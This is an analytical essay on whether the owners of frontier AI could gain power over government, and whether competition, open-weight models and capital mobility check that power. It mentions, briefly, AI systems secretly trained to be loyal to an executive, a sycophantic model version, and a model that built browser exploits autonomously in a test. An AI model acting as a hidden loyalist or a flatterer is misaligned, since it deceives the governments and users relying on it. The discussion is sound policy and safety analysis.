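# The political power of AI companies and their owners, and whether competition or capital mobility limits it

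## How ownership of AI could become power over government, and what might stop it

The political power of AI companies is the influence over laws, public spending and elections that comes from owning advanced artificial intelligence. Companies and rich people have long sought such influence, but now a few firms could come to control a technology that can do a large share of all work. Some writers expect those firms and their owners to gain lasting power over government. Others argue that competition between firms and people's ability to move their money elsewhere should prevent this.

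The AI owners in this dispute are the companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the best performance available at the time), the companies that own the chips and data centres that run them, and the founders and investors who control either. The group is small, and its members hold stakes in one another. *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, lists the key companies as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds that Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Google also sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

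An oligarch is a person whose private fortune is large enough to serve as a political resource, and who uses it that way. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2025), in *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, draws on Aristotle, for whom oligarchy meant rule by the wealthy, and on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who observes that oligarchs may disagree about everything except protecting their wealth. The most an oligarch can hope for is state capture, in which private parties shape the laws themselves. Instead of bribing an inspector to overlook a breach, for example, an oligarch might get the legislature to abolish the inspection, which may be perfectly legal.

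### The chain from profit to power

The case for worry rests on three claims, and one can accept any of them and still doubt the next. The first is that AI raises its owners' profits. The second is that these profits, together with control of a technology everyone else needs, give the owners influence over government. The third is that the owners use this influence to protect their profits from taxes, regulators and new competitors, which leaves them more to spend on further influence.

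In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues that many firms can survive ordinary price competition on thin margins, but a technology race has only one winner or a few. He says the winners then stay ahead by issuing updates, collecting patents and buying smaller rivals, which would rather sell than compete. Kurz divides a company's income into wages, a normal return on capital, and monopoly profit. He finds that monopoly profit reached 31% of US corporate income in the Gilded Age of 1870 to 1914, and has reached about 25% in the period that began in 1981. Kurz counts only tangible assets such as buildings and equipment as capital, so whatever a firm earns on its past spending on research or software counts as monopoly profit. A broader definition of capital would give a smaller share.

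Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, starts from labour instead. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, she argues that automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital and let small groups do what now takes many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of organisations that large have to persuade many people that the work is at least tolerable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that money is hard to turn into human labour today, since people have particular skills, refuse certain jobs and take decades to raise. An owner of AI could buy more computing power and run more copies. On this view, ordinary people would lose their one secure asset, which is labour that others need.

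These arguments depend to different degrees on AI becoming more capable. Hadshar says she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, if AI never advanced beyond its present level. The AI Now Institute holds that AI entrenches its owners whether or not it works well. The process Kurz describes was under way long before chatbots existed. Evidence about today's companies therefore bears directly on Kurz's and AI Now's arguments, but only partly on Hadshar's.

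AI Now reports that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, yet investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. These losses complicate the claim about profits, and the institute concludes that the industry's power is inflated and open to disruption. That may be right, but companies and their owners can fund politics from expected profits as well as earned ones, as long as investors keep believing those profits will come. Influence funded this way could shrink quickly if share prices fell.

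The statistical evidence is weakest for the claim that influence feeds back into wealth. Wim Naudé (2025), in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, reports that technology and digital fortunes grew from 3% of the world's billionaires in 2001 to over 13% in 2024, and compares the ten places with the most billionaires against indices of democracy. The United States, with 813 billionaires, declined on these indices over twenty years, while Germany and Canada, with 132 and 67, stayed stable. Naudé argues that German and Canadian fortunes are older and come more from industry, finance and retail, while digital fortunes bring tools of control with them. That might be right, but the explanation was made to fit two exceptions. China, second on the list, was a one-party state before it had any billionaires, and the growth of digital fortunes may have had little to do with democratic decline over the same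 two decades.

### Four routes into government

Campaign and lobbying money is the most visible route from owning AI to power over government. In the United States, a Super PAC, a type of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The effect of such spending on policy is harder to establish. *Constraints on Democracy*, a 2025 article in the Canadian journal *Perspectives*, describes a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 US policy outcomes between 1981 and 2002. Gilens and Page found that the preferences of median-income voters bore no relation to what government did, once they had accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups. The same article cites a study of 25 European countries, where government spending also tilted towards the preferences of high earners,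 although many of those countries strictly limit donations. If the tilt appears where campaign money is scarce, something else must be producing part of it. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, by Young, Banerjee and Schwartz, similarly argues from the Obama administration's record that writers on business influence have overemphasised donations and lobbying and neglected control over investment.

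A company can gain power over government by supplying something the state depends on, though this has less history in software than in weapons. Hadshar illustrates it with an invented company, Apex AI, which uses its technical lead to win three of the nine seats on a government council and provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor. The council uses Apex's systems to generate economic models, which forecast collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal fails. The story shows two dangers. One is dependence, in which a government that cannot change supplier without months of disruption hesitates to offend the one it has. The other is tampering, in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person in secret. Dependence is more likely because it requires only a contract and the lack of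 a good substitute, while tampering requires a crime that nobody detects.

The threat to invest elsewhere gives owners what political scientists call structural power, which is influence that comes from governments' fear of losing their investment. *Structural power of business* (Borenstein-Nativ, 2026) gives the classic definition as indirect influence without active lobbying. Its best-known theorist was Charles Lindblom of Yale, whose *Politics and Markets* (1977) set out what he called the privileged position of business. *Politics is no Match for Business* (Blokland) explains his argument that a government can command a citizen to pay a tax but cannot command a company to build a factory or hire anyone, so it has to offer inducements. Since voters throw out governments that preside over unemployment, any official who understands the job will look after business without being bribed or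 threatened. In a later article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom added that the penalty for unwelcome reform is automatic. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Without needing to conspire, employers each cut jobs or move for their own reasons, and the government gets the blame.

Blokland's own example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of two and a half million people. Tesla was putting an estimated €5 billion into the factory and about as much into a battery plant beside it, with an initial 14,000 jobs. Musk met federal ministers and the heads of the state government, and the state's economics minister posted admiring photographs. Politicians in a neighbouring state blamed one another for having missed the investment. The preparations included new zoning plans and moving a railway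 station two kilometres. Yet Tesla, which had planned to begin production in July 2021, opened the plant only in March 2022. Musk complained about the rules, but the company had to wait for environmental tests and for residents' objections to be considered. Tesla's structural power made officials eager to help but did not exempt it from the permit process.

The remaining route is control of information. Müller notes that struggling newspapers and television channels have become cheap to buy, and that social media platforms are more expensive but reach many countries at once. Kurz goes further and says that X and Meta, each controlled by one billionaire, can have decisive effects on any election, but the essay doesn't offer enough evidence for this. With AI, people may also come to rely on advisers whose answers favour the companies that made them, and an owner could run a separate, tailored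 persuasion campaign for every member of a legislature. Hadshar calls this the least-studied part of her argument, and grants that people may turn out to be quite good at resisting persuasion.

### What competition could do

Competition could interrupt the chain in several places, and success in one place does not guarantee success in another.

Competition can limit the profits of AI companies. If several companies sell models of similar quality, customers can bargain by threatening to switch, and much of the value of AI goes to the people who use it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing can run them, push prices down further. Kurz objects that competition in technology tends to produce a lasting winner, because would-be challengers find it more comfortable to cooperate with the leader. A price war among model developers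 may also do nothing to reduce the profits of the company that rents computing to all of them, and AI Now argues that the cloud providers gain from the boom whoever wins it. Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or of an essential input, can be low for models and high for chips at the same time.

Competition could also give governments alternative suppliers, which requires much less competition than driving down profits does. Even if three suppliers all earned enormous margins, a defence ministry could still reject one of them if it could move its work to another before the disruption became intolerable. But having many suppliers on the market is little help to a ministry whose staff, security clearances and software all fit a single company's product. Hadshar's article therefore recommends contracts that keep any one supplier from gaining too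 much influence, and wide sharing of the best systems where that is safe.

Finally, competition could set owners against each other in politics. Hadshar counts this among her reasons for hope, since most people who are powerful now would lose if one small group took control, and so have cause to resist it. An older version of this idea is pluralism, the theory that bargaining among many competing groups spreads power and improves decisions, which Lindblom had helped to found with his colleague Robert Dahl. By 1977 Lindblom doubted that business was just one more group. He accepted that companies quarrel with each other and with the government, but argued that they do not dispute private property, corporate autonomy or the distribution of wealth. Two AI companies could back opposing candidates over safety rules and still agree about taxes on data centres, or about preemption, a federal law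 that overrides state laws on the same matter. Such rivalry would stop any one owner from dominating, but it would do nothing for people who own no AI. Müller therefore puts his hope in trade unions, civil associations and democratic politics, which organise those people directly.

Lindblom's theory has its own difficulty. Scholars who stressed the state's dependence on capital struggled to explain why business so often loses, as Culpepper (2015) points out in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*. Amazon's search for a second headquarters, described in *Constraints on Democracy*, illustrates both that dependence and a business defeat. In 2017 Amazon invited bids, promising $5 billion of investment and 50,000 jobs, and 238 places made offers, more than half of which they never published. Amazon chose New York and Arlington, Virginia. Unions, neighbourhood organisers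 and some elected representatives fought the New York plan, and Amazon cancelled it.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Capital mobility is the ease with which owners can move money, new investment, a company's legal home or their own residence to another jurisdiction. Some of these are much easier to move than others. Owners can send money abroad in seconds, but a finished data centre stays where it is, although they can build the next one elsewhere.

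Much of the argument about mobility comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) applied this idea to governments and found that eighteenth-century writers had already thought carefully about the exit of the rich. Most wealth had been land, which a king could always find, but trade created movable wealth in the form of notes, shares and merchandise. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let a merchant send a fortune abroad without a trace, because it made sudden seizures pointless and forced rulers to govern more wisely than they might have intended. Adam Smith observed that the owner of such wealth is "properly a citizen of the world" and will leave a country that taxes it oppressively.

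From this history people draw three conclusions about mobility, and the conclusions do not agree.

Where exit is easy, owners lose one strong motive for seeking power over government, which is to protect themselves from confiscation. They can protect themselves by controlling the government or by keeping a way out, and keeping a way out is usually easier. Some therefore conclude that owners who can leave need not capture the state. But an owner who wants government contracts, subsidies or protection from competitors still has to get them from a government, and will do better by staying close to it. Hirschman also saw that the threat of exit is less effective in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners feel there is nowhere else to go. He expected owners there to rely on voice, making elaborate efforts to sway public opinion and policy, along with some concessions to reform. American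 AI owners fit that description with respect to the United States as a whole, though hardly with respect to any single state. The kind of wealth matters as well, since owners who cannot move their property would be expected to take more interest in controlling the government. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that AI's computing needs have increased business investment in fixed assets and, with it, the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture.

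Others expect the restraint to come from the rivals of an owner whose company already controls the government. Competing firms, investors and skilled workers can go abroad, leaving the state with less revenue and talent and making control of it less valuable. The French statesman Turgot hoped for something similar in 1778, when he wrote that America's openness to the oppressed would oblige European governments to be just. Hirschman's remarks on emigration suggest the opposite. When dissenters leave, the opposition shrinks, and he thought it obvious that this strengthens an authoritarian regime in the short run. Some regimes have deported their critics for that reason. So the departure of rivals restrains a dominant owner only if the government needs the revenue and talent they take with them; otherwise it leaves the owner with less opposition.

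When Hirschman turned from the eighteenth century to his own time, he concluded that the threat of leaving makes governments give way to owners. Capital still sometimes fled from arbitrary rulers, but it also fled from countries that wanted to tax the privileges of the rich or share out the gains of growth, and the threat of flight could amount to a veto on such policies. *Constraints on Democracy* gives the case of Peru, where Ollanta Humala won the presidency in 2011 on promises to restrain foreign investors in natural resources. The stock market fell 12.5% the next day. Humala's government dropped much of the programme and replaced eleven left-wing ministers with conservatives.

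The same article attempts a wider test, using surveys from 29 countries between 2000 and 2020. It measures political inequality as the gap in satisfaction with their country's democracy between the richest tenth of respondents and the fifth tenth, near the middle. The gap was larger where the law restricted capital movements less. The estimates imply a gap 84% smaller under the most closed rules than under the most open ones. That figure is fairly shaky, since the coefficient is about twice its standard error, and satisfaction with democracy is quite different from control over policy. The article also acknowledges that causation might run the other way, with powerful elites pushing through free movement of capital. A comparison of bank rescues in the financial crisis gives more specific support. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, whose work the political science site Good Authority describes,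 found that the American rescue was considerably less generous than the British one. They explain the difference by how easily business can relocate, since businesses that find it harder to leave have less bargaining power.

The same bargain can restrain a ruler and give asset owners influence over policy. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modelled a government that needs revenue from taxpayers who can put their assets out of its reach. The government benefits from deferring to these taxpayers' wishes about policy, because they then pay more willingly. The more mobile their assets, the better the bargain is for them. Bates and Lien took the rise of parliaments in western Europe as their motivating case, but the representation in their model is for people with movable property. They write in their working paper that the analysis shows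 how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over policy, and that it bears on the limits of political democracy as well as its origins.

### A ceiling on taxes

A small calculation shows why mobility cannot tell a good government from a bad one. Let t be the tax rate on some kind of wealth or income, and let B be the amount there would be to tax if the rate were zero. Suppose the amount that remains when the rate is t is proportional to (1 − t)^e. The number e measures how readily the tax base disappears, through flight or through investment that never happens: when the share owners keep falls by 1%, the base falls by about e per cent. Revenue is then

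R = t × B × (1 − t)^e.

A higher rate takes a bigger slice of a smaller base. Revenue peaks where the two effects cancel, which is where 1 − t = e × t, or

t = 1 / (1 + e).

If e is 0.5, so that the base is hard to move, a tax rate of 67% raises the most revenue, about 38% of B. If e is 2, the best rate is 33%, which raises about 15% of B. With the same e, a 67% rate would raise only about 7% of B, half as much.

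The formula sets the same ceiling for a despot who wants palaces, the case Montesquieu had in mind, and an elected government that wants hospitals, like the reformers in Hirschman's later pages. Either would raise less money by going past it. A government might still sensibly do so if it aimed to reduce the owners' political weight rather than raise money, since it could accept losing revenue when they left.

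Governments can also change e. *Constraints on Democracy* recommends that they coordinate their reforms, because owners gain less by moving capital to escape a tax when the destination has one too. Timing also affects e, as Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) showed in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, which corrected the cruder versions of Lindblom's thesis. They used a formal model to test whether every government under capitalism must respect the essential claims of owners, and found that in a static sense it need not. With the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. A tax on the profits owners spend on themselves, but not on those they reinvest, takes their money without giving them a reason to stop investing. But investment falls while owners expect such a policy and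 the government has not yet enacted it. Owners' leverage is therefore greatest between the announcement of a reform and its enactment, when democracies hold debates, votes and sometimes elections.

### What to ask of each case

Because so many mechanisms have opposing effects, we can't judge whether competition or mobility "worked" in a country without asking how easily the government and the company could replace each other. A government with several usable suppliers can drop one more easily than a government with only one, and a company that sells worldwide can lose a government customer more easily than a contractor with a single buyer. The time and cost of switching matter more than whether alternatives formally exist.

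Which assets can move also matters. An owner may threaten to move their residence, their money, the company's legal home and a planned data centre, but be able to move only one of them. Hirschman's reasoning predicts that owners will put their effort into politics when their important assets can't move.

Finally, it matters who gains when an owner loses a political fight. The winner may be the public, but it may equally be a competing owner, or a ruler who has just removed the only people strong enough to object.

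## Competition among the leading AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7%. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and several of these were free for anyone to download. These figures come from *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), who described a one-company market in their first draft and a fiercely competitive one in the revision. They still thought the industry might end up with one or a few dominant firms, because building a model costs so much more than running it.

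### Why economists expected a few winners

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the result. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and report that spending of this kind had been roughly tripling every year. Answering one user's question costs very little by comparison. If F is the cost of training, c the yearly cost of serving one user and q the number of users, the average cost per user is

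F / q + c.

Suppose c is $10. The table gives the average cost for two invented training budgets.

| Users | Cost per user if training costs $1 billion | Cost per user if training costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $110 | $10,010 |
| 100 million | $20 | $1,010 |
| 500 million | $12 | $210 |
| 1 billion | $11 | $110 |

With the smaller training budget, a developer with a billion users can charge each of them $12 and make a profit, while a competitor with 100 million users would lose $8 per user at that price. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two could. Here one firm would spend $11 billion to serve a billion users, and two firms with half the users each would spend $12 billion between them, so a second firm raises the total cost by 9%, compared with 91% under the larger budget. The tendency towards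 monopoly therefore depends on how large the training cost is relative to the market, and much of the dispute is about that ratio.

Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, the savings from using one product for many purposes. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice, so a company that trained a model for only one of these jobs would have to recover its costs from a much smaller market. Users also generate data that can improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this less important, since user data isn't the main source of improvement and a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. They take habit more seriously, because people who are used to one assistant seldom switch.

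Ties between developers and cloud companies could also keep newcomers out. Microsoft's investment made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while it was also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. A new developer without a cloud partner may have to rent computers from a company that backs one of its competitors.

The low prices of 2024 do not show whether these forces were at work. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of interchangeable products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. In the example above, the price would fall to $10, and nobody would recover the cost of training. Firms can keep selling at that price only while investors cover their losses. The digital platforms of the early 2000s lost money for years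 before a shake-out left one or a few of them with monopoly profits. A price war can therefore be expected early in a market that later becomes a monopoly, as well as in one that stays competitive.

### The case against a natural monopoly

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman used similar arguments about costs and user data to call for immediate government action. They proposed regulating AI companies like utilities, financing competitors or creating a public option. Goldstein and Salib replied in the *Minnesota Law Review* with *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which argues that high fixed costs do not protect a developer whose product others can soon imitate cheaply.

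Goldstein and Salib call this fast following. Citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they say the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by half about every eight months, or to an eighth in two years. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less than the leader ends up only slightly behind. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a much better model, and put its training cost at just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did. They argue that nineteenth-century railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight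 months.

They also dispute that training costs are large relative to the market. If GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and perhaps $5 billion to run, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, then training cost too little to keep competitors out. This is close to the first column of the table.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now because developers have changed how they improve their models. Until late 2024, progress came mostly from training on more human writing. It now comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right ones. This requires well-designed problems, which a large user base doesn't supply. Training too much on what users like can also do harm, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. Goldstein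 and Salib grant that user data might matter again if models have to learn practical trades by watching people work.

Goldstein and Salib's argument about imitation is stronger than their argument about cost. A company that spends $1 billion training a model has to do so again within months to stay in this market, and it needs researchers and chips in the meantime. They note that OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in February 2026, and treat these sums as evidence that investors will readily finance challengers to a company like Google. But the sums are also evidence that staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run. They acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, and attribute the losses to research and growth. But if a developer would lose its customers by stopping that research, the research is part of the cost of competing.

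### How close the leading models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. One can use this rate to convert a gap in points into a rough number of months.

In late October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the lead on the index at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*). Three points is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Within the month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra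 had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

No single developer leads at everything. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics when it came out but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a separate benchmark of valuable work such as chip design, finance and law. In its November results, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Such differences help several companies survive, because customers with different priorities will not all choose the same supplier, and some will pay for two.

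New companies have reached the frontier too. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it ranked among the top three developers, with Grok-2, on a leaderboard of users' preferences that Korinek and Vipra used. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index in April 2026, within three points of the best model then available. But both had an enormous fortune or company behind them. Korinek and Vipra describe the frontier as open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", but almost no one can afford those amounts.

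With three suppliers of nearly equal quality, a government that buys AI could probably replace one of them, at least as far as the models are concerned. But all three are American, so a government elsewhere that wants a non-American alternative has to look mainly to Chinese open-weight models.

### What open-weight models add

Epoch AI estimated that in October 2025 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. Its later analysis found that since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months and the gap 8 points. These two averages do not quite fit together, since the frontier advances 14 points a year and would need almost seven months to gain 8. The lag is longer on narrower tests. In October 2026 the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists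 a lag of about seven months on a visual test that involves assembling furniture. Overall, the lag seems to be four to seven months, and there is no sign that it is shrinking.

Developers' own comparisons are more favourable. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced the open-weight Kimi-K3 in July 2026. A day later, scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies that choose which benchmarks to publish can be expected to pick ones that suit them.

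Even a seven-month-old open-weight model restrains prices because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, a frontier company can charge a monopoly price only for things its newest model can do and no open-weight model can. Open weights also protect customers against being cut off, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that customers already have on their own machines. A ministry that kept a copy of GLM-5.3 in reserve would be better placed to argue with its main supplier, although switching would mean accepting a weaker model, and the ministry might not trust a Chinese one.

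But this kind of competition depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and, as Korinek and Vipra explain, because a latecomer with a second-rate model had no other way to gain influence. Once it had a competitive model, Muse Spark, Meta offered it only through its own service. Today's strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could also decide to offer their models only through their own services.

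Users still need computers to run a model whose weights are published. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most users have to rent data-centre machines from their owners. Chinese developers also need scarce chips to train new models. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

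Safety concerns may also limit competition from open-weight models. In a closed test environment, Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and use them to attack the browser. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Korinek and Vipra had warned that open release might stop being acceptable if models became dangerous enough. Open-weight models now help restrain the prices and terms of closed developers, and a ban on open release would leave customers with only those developers.

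### Prices fall and revenues rise

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye compared the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

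The price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology remove that premium. This would fit the account of fast following, though the data cannot separate the effect of competition from that of technology. Even a monopolist might cut its prices if its costs were falling quickly and lower prices attracted enough customers.

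Cheap models from the leading developers can also weaken their competitors. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to, because those companies keep making their own models cheaper at each level of performance. A customer satisfied with last year's abilities can buy them from OpenAI at a very low price and has less reason to try an open-weight model. Prices for the most capable models are still high. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2.

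The leading developers have kept growing despite competition. OpenAI expected revenue of a little over $13 billion in 2025. By March 2026, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite, its annualized revenue was more than $25 billion, and Anthropic was narrowing the gap. OpenAI's early dominance of revenue has weakened, but total sales have risen despite lower prices because customers are buying much more AI. A company's total sales matter more to its political power than the price it charges per query, since it pays lobbyists out of its total income and what investors will lend it.

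### Chips, factories and data centres

There is much less competition to supply the hardware that models run on. Nvidia supplied every leading developer in early 2024, and had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra quote. Nvidia designs its chips but relies heavily on TSMC of Taiwan to make them. TSMC in turn needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. Goldstein and Salib restrict their argument to models, and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

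AMD and Intel sell chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces the TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments from its second fiscal quarter of 2026 to its third. Google's chips are new competition for a near-monopolist, as Goldstein and Salib say. But Google already owns a cloud business and a frontier developer, and holds a stake in Anthropic, so its success in chips would add to its own power while reducing Nvidia's.

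A few very rich companies known as hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, own most of the data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for June 2026 reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. While demand outgrows capacity, owners of computing power have little reason to cut prices, even if the developers who rent it are competing hard for customers. The amount of new capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the shortage may ease, but only companies that can pay for new data centres will own that capacity.

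Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This gives the US government more authority over AI owners than any other government has, because the machines are on its territory. The concentration also leaves a small country that rents computing power with little leverage if the company it rents from objects to its laws.

### Competitors with the same investors

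Large technology companies have paid for much of the competition among developers. Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, and Korinek and Vipra report that by 2024 it had joined Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its new investors not to back its rivals. By February 2026 Amazon, already a backer of Anthropic, had also invested in OpenAI, so it now has a stake in both of the most important independent developers.

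An investor in two competitors gains little when one takes a customer from the other, and loses money if they force each other's prices down. How much this weakens competition depends on how much influence the investor has over the companies. Goldstein and Salib reply that new companies always get their capital from earlier successes, that Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI, and that the two quarrel as often as they cooperate. The frequent releases and falling prices support their view, since developers that had agreed to limit competition would be unlikely to release models so often or let prices fall.

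The risk is greater for companies that fall behind. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". They remove an independent developer without a formal merger that competition authorities would review in the usual way.

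Cross-investment also gives the investor a political interest in more than one company. As an investor, Amazon would gain from a law that helped both OpenAI and Anthropic, such as one that made data centres easier to build, and it would also gain from renting out data-centre capacity. On such questions there are fewer separate interests than developers.

### When a lead of a few months could be decisive

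All this evidence comes from a period when being three months behind was tolerable. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this might change. If AI systems come to do most of the research that improves AI, progress could become so fast that a three-month delay leaves a competitor far behind in ability.

Some simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose capability doubles every D months, and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

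2^(L / D).

A developer with a three-month lead has about 1.2 times its follower's capability if capability doubles every year, 2 times if it doubles every three months, and 8 times if it doubles every month. The follower is three months behind in each case, but the capability gap is larger when more doublings occur in that time.

The calculation also assumes that the delay stays the same. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop that would lengthen it, in which the developer with the best internal model does better research and so builds the next model sooner. The delay could also shorten, because researchers change jobs and a follower may be able to buy the leader's model and use it for its own work. But a leader that wanted to stay ahead could stop selling its best model.

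Cotra worries about what a company could do with such a lead. Police forces, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's system became far stronger than every other, Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." The government would then depend on that company for its security, and if the system were secretly loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect have staffed itself with double agents. Or the company might keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. In either case, competition would have failed as a check, even though several capable developers had existed until shortly before.

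One option is to keep several companies level, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe. Cotra prefers two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that competitors could do research with it too. The second would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop an executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. An outside body would have to verify that companies followed both rules.

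There are good reasons to doubt that capability will soon double every month. AI research needs chips for experiments, and additions to computing capacity double only every nine months, so most of such a speed-up would have to come from better methods. Progress may also become harder as the easy improvements run out, and Korinek and Vipra say their feedback loop depends on this not happening too quickly. AI was already writing more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, yet the top score on Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line since then. This may be compatible with steady doubling of some underlying ability, but the line should bend upwards if the doublings were coming faster.

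Current models are also weakest at parts of research that are needed for a speed-up. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six of these models tasks from its own work, they did best at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. I don't expect all of these weaknesses to last, because in six months frontier models went from struggling to win a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic level. Fable 5.2 also scored above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues reasonably call this "just one data point", but it points towards acceleration.

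An eightfold lead would not by itself make a company stronger than a state, because the company would still need electricity, chips and buildings that a government can seize or switch off. Cotra's scenario therefore requires a government that fails to notice the lead in time or depends on the company too much to act. Even so, the scenario makes today's close competition much weaker evidence about the future. The developers' positions in 2026 show that followers can catch up in months at the present rate of progress, which is reassuring only as long as a leader can't gain much in a few months.

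### Whether competitive industries are politically weaker

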